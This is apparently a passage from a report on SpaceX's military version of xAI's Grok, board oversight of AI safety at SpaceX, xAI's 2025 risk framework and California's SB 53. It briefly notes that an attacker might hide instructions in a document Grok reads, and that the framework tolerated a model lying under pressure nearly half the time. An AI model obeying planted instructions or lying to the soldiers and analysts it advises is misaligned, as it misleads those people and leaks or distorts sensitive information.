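So far, SpaceX is not known to have lost any government business because of Grok's failures. The failures are also imperfect evidence about the military version, because the public chatbot answers strangers and draws on posts from X, while the government can restrict who uses its version and what sources it draws on. They are better evidence of how carefully xAI tests its products before release, which is relevant to the military version because xAI makes both.

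The military version of Grok could fail in more serious ways. An analyst might trust a false answer that is confidently worded, or an attacker might hide instructions in a document that Grok reads. SpaceX warns that using AI could lead to the disclosure of classified information. Other companies' models have the same weaknesses, so it is useful to compare Grok with them on military tasks. The NSA's classified review might include such a comparison.

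If Grok did cause serious harm, the government could act against SpaceX as a whole by ending contracts at its convenience, declaring the company ineligible for new ones or revoking its clearances. It would be reluctant to do so, because losing its main launch provider would hurt the military more than Grok had. It would be much more likely to stop using Grok and keep buying launches from SpaceX.

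### Who oversees AI safety at SpaceX

No committee of SpaceX's board has AI safety among its stated duties. The board set up two committees for the company's stock market listing, one for audit and one for pay and nominations. The full board oversees the company's main risks, and the executives, chiefly Musk, manage them. OpenAI, by contrast, set up a board committee for safety and security in 2024.

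Few of SpaceX's directors have experience with AI developers. Luke Nosek sat on the board of DeepMind, the British AI company, before Google bought it in 2014. Donald Harrison of Google has left SpaceX's board. Still, formal oversight has improved since Musk was xAI's only director. SpaceX's board can ask questions and could form a safety committee at any time, but it cannot remove Musk.

xAI once had a formal duty to the public. It began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a stated public benefit as well as profit. It dropped that status by May 2024, so neither merger was the cause. The practical loss was probably small, since only the company itself, its directors and its shareholders could have enforced the duty, and Musk controlled the company.

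A published safety framework is more useful because outsiders can compare it with what the company does. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 covered the risks that a model would help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or that people would lose control of it. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information and lie less than half the time in a test that pressured it to lie. The limit on lying is very loose for a system that advises soldiers.

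SpaceX could not simply abandon such commitments after the merger. The California law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers, regardless of who owns them, to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. SpaceX lists SB 53 and a similar New York law among the rules that may affect its AI business. Neither law requires strict limits, so SpaceX can comply with a weak framework.

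SB 53 also protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The protection could matter in cases like that of a former engineer who alleges that he lost his job over safety warnings. A board without a safety committee depends heavily on staff willing to report problems.

### The case for one company

The Pentagon needs secure computing in the United States, and xAI has built large data centres unusually fast. *SpaceX in Negotiations With DOW Over AI Computing Capacity* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in July 2026 SpaceX was in talks to supply the department with data-centre capacity for running AI models. xAI could have offered this on its own, but SpaceX brings staff with security clearances, two decades of experience with government contracts, and money. The money matters because a military that builds its work around an AI model needs the supplier to survive, and xAI's survival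 was less certain while it was a separate company.

A combined service could also work better in the field. Starshield can connect a remote unit, and Grok could summarise reports or sort sensor data over that connection, with one company responsible for making the parts work together. This is mostly a plan so far. The Starshield name on Grok for Government shows how SpaceX wants to sell the two products, but not that Grok works better with Starshield than a competitor's model would. The Pentagon praised Grok's arrival on GenAI.mil for "eliminating vendor lock", meaning dependence on a single supplier, but buying launches, communications and AI from SpaceX would increase that dependence.

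The accountability argument is that SpaceX has far more to lose than xAI did if Grok embarrasses or endangers the government. As a separate company, xAI had at most $200 million at stake in its first Pentagon contract, while SpaceX earns roughly $3.7 billion a year from federal agencies. A sensible owner in that position would test Grok more carefully than xAI did.

This works only if the government could credibly take its business elsewhere. During a public quarrel in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. Neither man carried out his threat, probably because NASA had no other American spacecraft ready to replace Dragon and SpaceX had no other customer as large as the government.
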